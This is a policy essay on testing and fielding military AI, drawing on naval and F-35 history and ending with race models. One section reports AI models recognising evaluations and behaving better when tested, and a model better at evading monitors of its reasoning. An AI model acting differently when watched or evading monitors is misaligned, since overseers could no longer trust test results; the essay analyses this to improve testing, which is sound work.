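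Once torpedoes were running at the right depth, the magnetic exploder proved unreliable too, partly because the earth's magnetic field is different in Rhode Island and the Pacific. In June 1943 the Pacific Fleet's commander, Chester Nimitz, told his submarine crews to switch it off and rely on the contact firing pin, which was also faulty. In July the submarine Tinosa fired at a disabled Japanese tanker from an ideal position, square to its side, and at least eight torpedoes hit without exploding.

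Lockwood, who by then commanded all the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had a crew fire torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii until one failed to explode, and divers recovered it. His staff then dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. The exploder failed seven times in ten when the warheads hit squarely and about half as often when they hit at an angle. Newport's firing pin had the opposite fault to the British shells, which had worked head-on and failed at an angle. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter pins, and submarines began sailing with reliable torpedoes in the fall of 1943, almost two years after the United States entered the war.

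Testing had been skipped because of its cost, but a fishing net and a crane were enough to find two of the three faults. Lockwood had the advantage of starting from what crews had seen in use and not having to defend the design.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

Unlike an artillery shell, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

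The improvement may be real, or the model may have recognized more of the simulations and behaved well in them. Suppose a model acts improperly in 1 percent of real tasks, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and never acts improperly in a test it recognizes. It will misbehave about twice in 1,000 test tasks but about ten times in 1,000 real ones. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the lower rate more precise.

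Testers can measure how well a model recognizes a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked them to judge which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Human judges scored about 92 percent. Newer models are probably better at this than the ones tested.

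Researchers have also tried to turn off a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal activity patterns that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Outside testers can do this only if the contract gives them access to the model's internals. The method is also imperfect, because suppressing those patterns may change other things about the model's behavior.

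Unlike most outside testers, the Department of Defense has a daily supply of real requests, from the users of GenAI.mil. Testers could remove sensitive details from some of these requests, plant a hazard in a few, such as a forged instruction inside a document, and run them through the ordinary system. A model would find these much harder to recognize as tests than scenarios written for the purpose.

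### What an outside reviewer could establish

In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, showed how much a skilled outsider can establish about a model's safety. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

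When the safety of a deployment depends on what a model cannot do, a buyer should be wary of relying on that limit for the length of a contract, because the next model may not have it. The acceptance test has to measure the ability again each time the supplier replaces the model.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official with only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about that monitoring. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that could embarrass it, and the department would learn less about a supplier that allowed none.

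### Military versions and classified networks

Soldiers may use a version of a model that no one has tested. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refused less often when they handled classified material. That makes sense for analysts who work with secrets, but it means that tests of the public Claude's refusals are weak evidence of how often the government models refuse. Qi and colleagues found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and this training may take place after the developer has finished its own tests.

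An integrator's software changes the conditions further. Inside a targeting system, a model may receive sensor reports instead of typed questions, and its answer may appear on a map without the caveats the model gave. Testing the model alone can show that it works, but failures may come from how it interacts with the rest of the system.

Developers also see much less of how people use their models on a classified network. In a commercial service, a developer can run automated monitors over requests and investigate suspicious ones, subject to its privacy promises. Staff without clearance cannot do this with secret material, so they may have to test on invented tasks and may never hear about a failure. OpenAI's agreement lets its engineers work alongside military staff, which could give those engineers a better view of how the models are used, but a company's own engineers should not be the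 only testers.

Secrecy is a reason for the department to run the final test itself, on the network where it will use the model. Its operational testers have the clearances, but few specialize in frontier AI. CAISI has the specialists but may not have enough people with the right clearances. A joint team could cover both needs if the department arranged the clearances before the contract started.

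### A realistic acceptance test

The tester should start with the complete system, including the model version on the network, its filters and standing instructions, and the integrator's software. If the model can send messages or change files, the tester should let it do so in an isolated copy that matches the real system as closely as possible.

The tasks should come from real work and include the conditions that make it hard. Reports may be garbled, contradict each other or arrive in Korean. A user may be in a hurry and insist on an answer the evidence does not support. A captured document may contain hidden hostile text. For each deployment, officials should write down the conditions they expect, as the Admiralty could have done with the range and angle in its battle plans, and rerun the test when those conditions change. A model that the department accepted for office work would need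 a new test before a command used it to choose targets.

The contract should also specify what happens if the model can recognize the test. Testers could mix their tasks with real ones and ask both the model and a separate model trained to spot tests to tell them apart. If either does much better than chance, a good result should not count toward acceptance until the testers have made the tasks more realistic. The model will probably still recognize some tests, so testers should also compare how it behaves when it mentions being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't.

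The grader in a test can be faulty, as the Mark 14's depth recorder was. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, which is cheap, but a grader from the same developer may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Human specialists should check a random sample of the grades, including those for answers the grader approved.

Testing under realistic conditions is expensive, though it may cost less than it sounds. If a test has 500 realistic tasks and each takes two specialists a full day to prepare, run and grade, the test takes 1,000 working days. At $1,500 a day, that is $1.5 million, less than 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling on one of the 2025 agreements. By comparison, when the Admiralty tested 15-inch shells against thick armor, each shot used up plate worth about 17 times the price of the shell.

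## Setting the delivery schedule

A realistic test that takes 1,000 working days costs little compared with a $200 million contract, but officials who have promised a quick delivery may still skip it. Whether a deadline leads officials to cut testing depends largely on which part of the work they hurry. In 1905 the Admiralty hurried the assembly of a battleship, but it had already tried the riskiest parts elsewhere, and the ship worked.

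### HMS Dreadnought

Portsmouth dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on October 2, 1905, and sent the ship to sea for trials on October 3, 1906. Battleships of the time usually took about three years to build. Up to 3,000 men worked on Dreadnought, nearly 70 hours a week.

The year and a day does not include the preparation. A design committee had been meeting since January 1905, and the dockyard had ordered and shaped steel for months before the official start, using a few standard sizes of plate to save cutting and sorting. Heavy guns and turrets took longest to make, so the Admiralty used some already on order for two earlier battleships, Lord Nelson and Agamemnon, which took more than three years to finish.

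Dreadnought's turbines were its biggest risk, since every earlier battleship had piston engines. But the navy had already run turbines in destroyers, and in a 1904 comparison the turbine cruiser Amethyst used much less coal at high speed than similar ships with piston engines.

The deadline did not cut into the final trials either. After steam and gun trials, Reginald Bacon, who later ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, took the ship to the Mediterranean and Trinidad in early 1907 to look for faults. His crew found that the steering engine was too weak to straighten the rudder at higher speeds. The mast stood behind a funnel, so smoke and heat reached the men at the top who were meant to watch where the shells landed.

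The Admiralty began its next class of battleships in December 1906, after Dreadnought's first trials, and moved the mast from behind the funnel. It put the mast back behind the funnel in several later ships, so finding a fault early did not guarantee that designers would remember it. The Admiralty had also started three battlecruisers with turbines and 12-inch guns before Dreadnought went to sea, so it waited for trials only with its battleships.

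### The 15-inch gun

In 1912 the Admiralty took a bigger risk. It wanted 40 guns of 15-inch calibre for the five battleships of the Queen Elizabeth class, and nobody in Britain had made one. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, the navy rushed the gun into production without the usual long prototype stage. Archibald Moore, the director of naval ordnance, staked his "professional existence" on the gun. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, recalled in his memoirs that proving a trial gun first would have taken a year and left the five ships with smaller guns.

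The Admiralty ordered the guns and had the makers finish one about four months ahead of the others. Gunners fired it to measure its range and accuracy. If the barrel had cracked, the makers could have changed the remaining guns, which were still in the workshop. It was too late to change the size of the gun, because designers had already planned the turrets and ships around it, and Churchill admitted that a complete failure would have been a disaster.

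The makers built two prototypes to different designs. The second had a new breech mechanism from Armstrong's Elswick works, and its inner tube failed in proof testing. According to NavWeaps, the Elswick breech would probably have gone into every production gun if that prototype had passed. Early proof testing therefore changed what the navy mass-produced, even though the navy had already placed the order.

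The gamble also had a substantial safety margin. The designers had largely scaled up a 13.5-inch gun that the navy already knew. According to the Admiralty's 1921 gunnery handbook, which NavWeaps reproduces in part, British designers required steel strong enough for 1.5 to 2 times the expected load and calculated its strength conservatively. By the German method, the margin was 2 to 2.7.

Faults in a gun also appear quickly. The 15-inch barrel lasted about 335 rounds, so a few weeks of firing could cover much of its working life. The early firing didn't reveal that the armor-piercing shells were weak, though, because nobody was testing them against thick armor at an angle.

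### The boilers

Two decades earlier, the navy had hurried another new technology, the water-tube boiler, with worse results. In the old cylindrical boiler, hot gas passed through tubes surrounded by a large mass of water. A water-tube boiler has the water inside the tubes and the fire outside, so it holds less water, raises steam faster and can work at higher pressure. The French navy and French mail steamers already used one made by the Belleville company.

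The Admiralty put Belleville boilers in a small gunboat, Sharpshooter, for trials. Before it had long experience with them, it ordered 48 for each of two very large cruisers, Powerful and Terrible, and then fitted them in most of its new battleships and big cruisers. Crews reported leaks, breakdowns and heavy coal consumption. William Allan, a marine engineer and Member of Parliament, campaigned against the boilers for years, and in September 1900 the Admiralty appointed a committee under Vice-Admiral Compton Domvile.

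The Boiler Committee reported early in 1901 that water-tube boilers were right for warships, but that the Belleville type had no advantage that made it the best choice. It advised the navy to try four other types and to stop fitting Bellevilles except in ships where a change would cause delay. By 1904, after sea trials, it preferred two of the four, the Babcock & Wilcox and the Yarrow. Dreadnought had Babcock & Wilcox boilers, so its builders benefited from long trials, which the Bellevilles had never had.

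A trial in a small gunboat with a picked crew could not show how Belleville boilers would last in a big ship with ordinary stokers, and by the time that evidence arrived the navy had committed much of its new fleet. In the Admiralty's defense, the committee agreed that the old boilers had to be replaced, bad workmanship and untrained stokers caused some of the trouble, and many Belleville ships served for years. Sending one sample ahead works if its faults appear before the rest are finished, which could take weeks for a gun but took months at sea for a boiler.

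### Building the F-35 before testing it

The Department of Defense started the F-35 fighter program in 2001 and planned for production to overlap heavily with development. It bought jets for about ten years while pilots were still flying the development tests. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the department's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production years before the first flight test "acquisition malpractice".

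By June 2018 the department had received 213 aircraft that needed refits for faults found in testing, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). The program office put the total refit cost at $1.4 billion and expected to have bought more than 501 aircraft by the end of operational testing, then due in 2019.

Testing did not end until September 2023, largely because a simulator was years late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) shows that the program had by then delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total. The department approved full-rate production in March 2024, several years after the factory had reached or come close to that rate.

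The $1.4 billion, about a third of 1 percent of the program's $406 billion acquisition cost, can understate the cost of concurrency because it counts only the refits that the department expected to make. In 2017 the program's head, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, floated a plan to leave 108 Air Force jets without the changes they needed for full combat use. In *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*, the watchdog group POGO valued those jets at more than $21 billion.

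The refit figure also leaves out faults that officials chose not to fix. In 2008 Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, discovered that the jet's cooling system needed more air from the engine than planned. It asked for a design change in 2013, but program officials judged it too late. GAO reported in 2024 that the extra engine wear had added $38 billion to the expected lifetime cost, about 27 times the refit bill. Concurrency may not have caused the original mistake, but a program at an earlier stage of design could have corrected it for less money.

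Refusing delivery did not solve the problem either. When an upgrade to the F-35's computers ran late, the department would not accept new jets without it, but Lockheed kept building them at the contracted rate and parked them. According to a later GAO report, Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of the following year's drop in readiness on new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays. A contract that ties acceptance to a test should also tie the production rate to that test.

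### Weighing a refit against a year

A buyer can take a jet now and refit it later, or wait a year for one that needs no refit. The average F-35 cost $140.6 million, according to GAO's 2018 report. If a jet serves for 30 years, each year of service costs about $4.7 million before fuel and maintenance, a rough measure of what a year is worth to the buyer.

If an unrefitted jet can do a share *f* of its job, taking it *t* years early is worth *f* × *t* × $4.7 million. Early delivery is worthwhile if this exceeds the refit cost per jet, which is $2.8 million if the $1.4 billion is spread over 501 jets and $6.6 million if it is spread over only the 213 already delivered.

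| Refit cost per jet | Share of the job it must do if one year early | If three years early |
|---|---|---|
| $2.8 million | 60% | 20% |
| $6.6 million | 140%, so it cannot pay | 47% |

A jet that arrives three years early can be worth having even if it does little more than train pilots, and an extra year would be worth much more in a war. This calculation leaves out crashes and faults like the engine's, which no affordable refit could fix.

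Refitting an AI model costs very little by comparison, since the department can load a new version. But a new version can't recover leaked secrets or undo a strike on the wrong building. The main downside of hurrying a model is therefore the harm it does before anyone replaces it.

### The 30-day deadline

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 9, 2026 memo to the department's senior leaders, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, so a company that can't meet the deadline may lose the sale.

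Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. The list also includes contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs to run on a military network. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". In a speech three days later, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

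The memo also specifies what the department must measure. Seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, had six months to give users a first demonstration and must report monthly on how quickly they deploy. The CDAO ranks other AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on usage and mission impact. None of these measures explicitly covers errors or accidents, although "mission impact" could include them and the memo's classified annex could contain other measures.

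Some good arguments support the claim that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Newer models are usually more capable and often more reliable, so a soldier with last year's model may get more wrong answers. Hegseth also wants to learn from use, with feedback "within days not years". The history of the Mark 14 torpedo supports him, since submarine crews found faults that years of official testing had missed. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary, told reporters the Pentagon's mistake was to depend on one model, because any supplier can fall behind. One official told Vincent that work which takes 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems. Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race, an argument that depends on what rival states do.

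But the submarine crews found those faults by attacking ships with torpedoes that didn't work. Field use also reveals only the failures that users notice. Soldiers will notice a model that is slow or refuses a request, but they may never learn that it left one report out of a summary. Hegseth estimated neither risk in the unclassified memo, and which is larger must depend on the task.

As a rough estimate, suppose 500,000 people use a model every working day, and a new version saves each of them an extra minute a day. At $60 an hour, the time saved over a month of 21 working days is worth $10.5 million. If a month of testing would catch a fault that has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious loss, delaying the upgrade for testing is worthwhile only if that loss would exceed about $1 billion. For office work, that is a strong argument for upgrading quickly.

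By the same calculation, a month's delay costs $21,000 for a tool that 1,000 staff use to plan strikes, and waiting is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $2.1 million. Even if each minute were worth 50 times as much, the threshold would be $105 million, and one strike on the wrong target could easily cost more than that. A single 30-day deadline for every use is therefore hard to defend.

### Whose testing the deadline squeezes

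The 30 days start at public release, so a developer can test for as long as it likes beforehand without missing the deadline. The deadline limits the time engineers have to adapt the model for government networks and the time the department has to test the result. A realistic test requiring 1,000 person-days would fit into a month if the department had about 48 specialists free. It would need them again for each supplier's next release.

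The department could also start testing earlier. If its testers shared the government's early access to models under the June executive order, they could find faults before the delivery period began, much as the Admiralty did with the 15-inch gun.

Some tests should be safe from the Barrier Removal Board because Congress put them in law. These include operational testing before full production of major weapons and the AI assessments under Section 1533. But the department sets its own pass marks for the AI assessments, so it could meet the law with an easy test. In *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise contractors, think the department may favor speed and fewer constraints on use when it carries out the act's AI sections.

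Tillipman objects that Hegseth's approach frames governance requirements as barriers. An official who doesn't want a test dropped to meet the deadline should make passing it a condition of acceptance in the agreement. Suppliers would then at least know that passing the test matters as much as delivering on time.

### How fast the models arrived

*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a department press release from February 2026, reports more than a million users in GenAI.mil's first two months. Hegseth promised in his January speech that Grok would join "later this month", but it arrived seven months late, on August 31.

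ChatGPT took almost as long. Work on a military version began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It went live on the same day as Grok, after months of security testing. A former defense official called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds a separate environment for the model while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

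These delays suggest that the memo did not abolish testing, at least for unclassified work. They also don't show that the 30-day target is impossible, because a first installation takes much longer than an update to an existing system. But the tests that Nextgov describes concern the security of the environment, and would not show whether ChatGPT gives sound advice about logistics or behaves differently when there are no signs of monitoring. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the GenAI.mil models for combat, which reduces the harm a failure could cause.

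The department moved faster where the stakes were higher. It blacklisted Anthropic in late February, and by September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems, including the Palantir targeting work, had moved to other suppliers. He told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster. Speed and user preference are reasons to use a model, but they aren't evidence that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. In this case the haste came more from the quarrel with Anthropic than from the 30-day rule.

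The generative AI tools the department fielded are widely used. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said at a conference in September that about 80,000 people had been using generative AI when the administration took office, and that about 500,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users now used it almost daily. He also plans to extend frontier models to secret and top-secret networks (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026), published a day later, reports more users in one week than Mazol's total, so the department may be counting users in different ways. Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, worried at the same conference that computing capacity would run short. If it does, testing will compete with users for the same machines.

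It has also become harder to find out who answers for these systems. In the fall the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program. By contrast, Moore staked his career on the 15-inch gun, and everyone at the Admiralty knew whom to blame if it failed.

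### Sending one group ahead

A contract could keep the 30-day deadline and still follow the Admiralty's method. The supplier would meet the deadline by delivering the new model to a pilot group. Everyone else would keep the old model until the new one had passed the acceptance test and no serious fault had appeared in the pilot.

A pilot group of 5,000 people who each gave the model five tasks a day would produce 525,000 tasks in a month. That is enough to catch quite rare errors if someone checks the answers, so the department would need specialists to review a random sample. The group should include ordinary users working under ordinary pressure, rather than hand-picked testers.

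Some faults will take longer than a month to appear. For example, staff may gradually stop checking a model that is usually right. A short pilot would miss this, just as the Sharpshooter trials missed the trouble with stokers. For work where a mistake could kill someone, the contract should set a longer pilot and require the supplier to keep the old model running until the pilot ends.

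## Allowing for what the rival state does

A longer pilot delays deployment, and Hegseth's main reason for moving quickly is that another state may field military AI first. Race pressure, the incentive to cut testing because a rival may get there first, depends on what each government believes the other has ordered, and governments can be badly wrong about that. Before 1914 Britain and Germany published most of their battleship orders, so historians can compare what each believed with what the other was doing.

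### Order and counter-order

Tirpitz wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online, he reasoned that such a fleet could fight a defensive war in the North Sea and would push Britain into treating Germany as an equal. Britain at first did little in response to the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Its rule was to match the next two navies combined, and until well after 1906 it worried more about France and Russia.

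Dreadnought brought the British and German naval programs into direct competition. Germany's third navy law, in 1906, added six large cruisers, and the navy moved to three dreadnought-type ships a year. Britain's new Liberal government wanted money for social programs, so it ordered three ships a year and then, in 1908, only two. That year Germany raised its rate to four, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight.

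After a crisis over Morocco in 1911, Germany planned a fifth naval law that would add three battleships. In March 1912, Churchill responded by announcing that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany's existing program and build two ships for every one Germany added to it, but Germany passed the law anyway.

| Program year | British orders | German orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 3 | 3 |
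| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |

The British figures leave out ships that dominions and colonies paid for, and one of the German ships of 1906 had smaller guns than a true battlecruiser. British restraint in 1908 did not slow German shipbuilding, but it was hardly a fair test, because Tirpitz had introduced his new law in parliament before he could have known about that restraint.

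Between 1898 and 1912, British naval spending rose from roughly £24 million to £45 million, and German naval spending from roughly £6 million to £22 million. Britain raised taxes to pay for its ships, but Germany's parliament resisted new taxes, Germany's debt had already doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the army wanted the money too. Germany had little chance of winning the naval race after 1909, but Tirpitz kept asking for ships.

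### Mulliner and the scare of 1909

Britain's order for eight ships was based on a forecast that proved wrong. Seligmann reports in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. After reports of early German orders reached it in late 1908, it thought Germany might have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. At the end of March 1912, Germany had nine in service.

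Part of the explanation was innocent, since the Schichau yard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers.

The British had good information about what Germany could build, but they mistook evidence that it could build faster for evidence that it was doing so. Their naval attaché, Philip Dumas, toured the German yards in 1906 and reported that six of them could each finish a battleship within two years. Because heavy guns set the pace of construction, the Admiralty also watched Krupp, whose Essen works was growing by about five acres a year.

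In May 1906, H. H. Mulliner of the Coventry Ordnance Works had told the Admiralty about Krupp's expansion. His firm was short of naval orders and stood to gain if ministers became alarmed. In July 1909, a member complained in Parliament that the firm's valuable plant stood idle (Hansard 1909).

According to Seligmann, the Admiralty already knew about Krupp's expansion in 1905, a year before Mulliner wrote, and it did not trust him. Captain Henry Jackson, who oversaw the navy's ships and equipment, noted on Mulliner's letter: "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." This evidence counts against *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page on the arms-trade website Arming All Sides, which calls the scare "A Cooked Up Conspiracy".

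Mulliner may have had more success with politicians. The Gisborne Times (1909) reported his claim that he met cabinet ministers in February 1909 and that the government accepted his conclusions. This is only his account, and by then the Admiralty was making much the same case. Whether or not he influenced the government, arms firms benefited from the scare. *Armaments Firms, the State* (2011), a study of British military orders, finds that naval orders expanded rapidly between 1909 and 1914.

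AI companies now pass on warnings of the same kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI telling the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI may be right, but it also sells to the Department of Defense and would benefit from lighter rules. Jackson's note would make a sensible contract procedure. If an official wants to waive a safety test because a rival is ahead, the waiver should rest on a written intelligence assessment, not a supplier's account. The assessment should also specify whether the rival has fielded a system or only could field one.

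### Did rivalry make the ships less safe?

Britain's record gives some support to the claim that rivalry lowers safety, but less than one might expect. The hurried ships mostly worked, and the shells were weak because of an unrealistic test that predated the scare. Three British battlecruisers did blow up at Jutland, killing more than 3,300 men. Many historians put much of the blame on crews who stacked propellant charges outside the magazines to fire faster, which was also haste but was not caused by a shipbuilding deadline.

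Germany, which was trying to catch up, took more care in some areas. It did not start building its first dreadnought, Nassau, until July 1907, and the navy laws let its designers and shipyards plan years ahead. Tirpitz funded trials in which the navy set off explosives against old ships and then against specially built sections of modern hull. These trials helped designers place an armored wall deep inside the ship to contain the blast of a torpedo or mine.

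The protection seems to have worked. In October 1914 a single mine sank the new British battleship Audacious, whereas the German battlecruiser Seydlitz got home from Jutland with over 5,000 tons of water aboard after being hit by a torpedo and more than 20 heavy shells. Two ships are weak evidence, however, and the British battleship Marlborough also survived a torpedo at Jutland. German designers also had an easier task. Germany had built wider docks, which allowed wider ships, and ships meant for the North Sea could carry less fuel and give crews less room.

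Germany was not careful about everything. It changed how its crews handled propellant only after a fire at Dogger Bank in 1915 burned out two of Seydlitz's turrets.

Rivalry was a reason to pay for underwater protection, because a smaller fleet that expected to fight a larger one could not risk losing ships to single torpedoes. A competing state will probably spend on the kinds of AI safety that help it win, such as reliability and security against theft or tampering. The naval case gives much less reason to expect it to pay for alignment research, or for safeguards that mainly protect people outside the contract.

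### Agreeing on limits

Shipyards could not have ended the Anglo-German naval race by agreeing to build less, because the governments placed the orders. In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany was willing to accept British superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain saw little to gain, since it was already winning the race. According to 1914-1918-online, the talks never had a chance, partly because Germany's naval secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, could block any agreement he disliked.

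The Washington Treaty of February 1922 succeeded. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets, with the first three in a ratio of 5:5:3. They agreed to scrap dozens of ships, stop building battleships for ten years with a few exceptions, and limit new ones to 35,000 tons. All of them were short of money after the war, and Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the national budget. No government had to promise neutrality in return.

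The treaty also made an exception for safety, letting governments add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. An agreement that capped computing power for training AI models could similarly exempt computing power for testing them. Without such an exception, a cap can make safety the easiest thing to cut. For example, the treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and several navies saved weight by giving their new cruisers thin armor.

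Limits on AI models are harder to verify than limits on battleships, which can be counted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for an AI model. The paper therefore sees more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, under which states tell each other about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

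Sharing safety methods may be easier still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, and point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks revealing secrets. To keep this option open, an official has to negotiate the right to pass on a supplier's safety methods, since the supplier would otherwise own them.

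### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of a race to develop powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

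Suppose two teams choose their safety levels before they know their own abilities. A team that adds a little safety benefits if it wins, which happens half the time. But it also loses the race slightly more often, at a rate of 1/μ for each unit of safety, and each loss costs it *e* × *s*. The two effects balance when

½ = *es*/μ, so *s* = μ/(2*e*)

With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster, and four teams choose 0.25. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose full safety.

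In this model, the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's abilities. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. To win, the other team would have to set its safety below *s* − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. The smaller the lead, the lower that level is. When μ and *e* are 1, the average lead is a third, so average safety falls from a half to a third once the teams can see each other's abilities.

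Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe combined this kind of contest with the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection makes its rival feel less safe. According to Hatz, they found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. More surprisingly, they found that investment in safety can increase overall risk, because states respond to a safer technology by deploying it sooner, when it is less mature.

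Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager returned to the question of information with a model in which a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They called a race more decisive when a small lead raised that chance by more, and more decisive races were usually more dangerous. Learning that a rival is far ahead or far behind reduces the pressure to cut corners, while learning that it is close increases it. Making abilities public was safer than letting each side know only its own, but only if the race was decisive enough.

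These results assume that safety work slows a team down, but a developer that catches a fault early may finish sooner. The models also treat a state as a single player, although the Department of Defense buys from several competing companies. The models are most useful for working out which changes would reduce the pressure to cut safety work.

### A two-state example

Two states are developing the same military system. Being first is worth 1, being second is worth *v*, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both test fully, each has a 50 percent chance of being first and the chance of disaster is 1 percent. A state that cuts its tests while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first to 70 percent and the chance of disaster to 10 percent. It gains from cutting if

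0.90 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) > 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*)

which is true when *v* is below 0.6. If the rival has already cut its tests, the chance of disaster is 10 percent whatever the first state does. Cutting then raises its chance of being first from 30 to 50 percent at no extra risk, so it pays whenever *v* is below 1.

| What the state and its rival do | Value to the state if second place is worth 0.5 | If second place is worth 0.8 |
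|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.743 | 0.891 |
| The state cuts, the rival tests | 0.765 | 0.846 |
| The state tests, the rival cuts | 0.585 | 0.774 |
| Both cut | 0.675 | 0.810 |

When second place is worth 0.5, each state cuts testing regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had tested. An agreement to test would help them, but each would be tempted to break it.

When second place is worth 0.8, a state should test if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will. In that case, a false rumor like the one in 1909 could start a race that neither side wants, and a credible look at the rival's tests could prevent one.

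The assumption about two careless states is harsh. If each state's shortcuts added an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of disaster would be 19 percent if both took them. Taking shortcuts because a rival had would be worthwhile only when *v* was below 0.6, so one state's shortcuts would not automatically justify the other's.

Faster testing changes the result even without an agreement. Suppose the department hires enough testers that skipping the tests raises a state's chance of being first only from 50 to 55 percent. Then, for any positive value of *v*, a state facing a rival that tests no longer gains by skipping them. This is a strong argument for spending on test staff and computing capacity, which a government can do on its own.

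The example also shows how a safety improvement can backfire, as Stafford and colleagues warned. Suppose better safeguards lower the risk from skipped tests from 10 to 4 percent, and second place is worth 0.8. Skipping tests is now the better choice even against a rival that tests, so both states skip them, and the chance of disaster rises from 1 to 4 percent. A contract that pays for new safeguards should therefore keep the acceptance test.

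### Is military AI an arms race?

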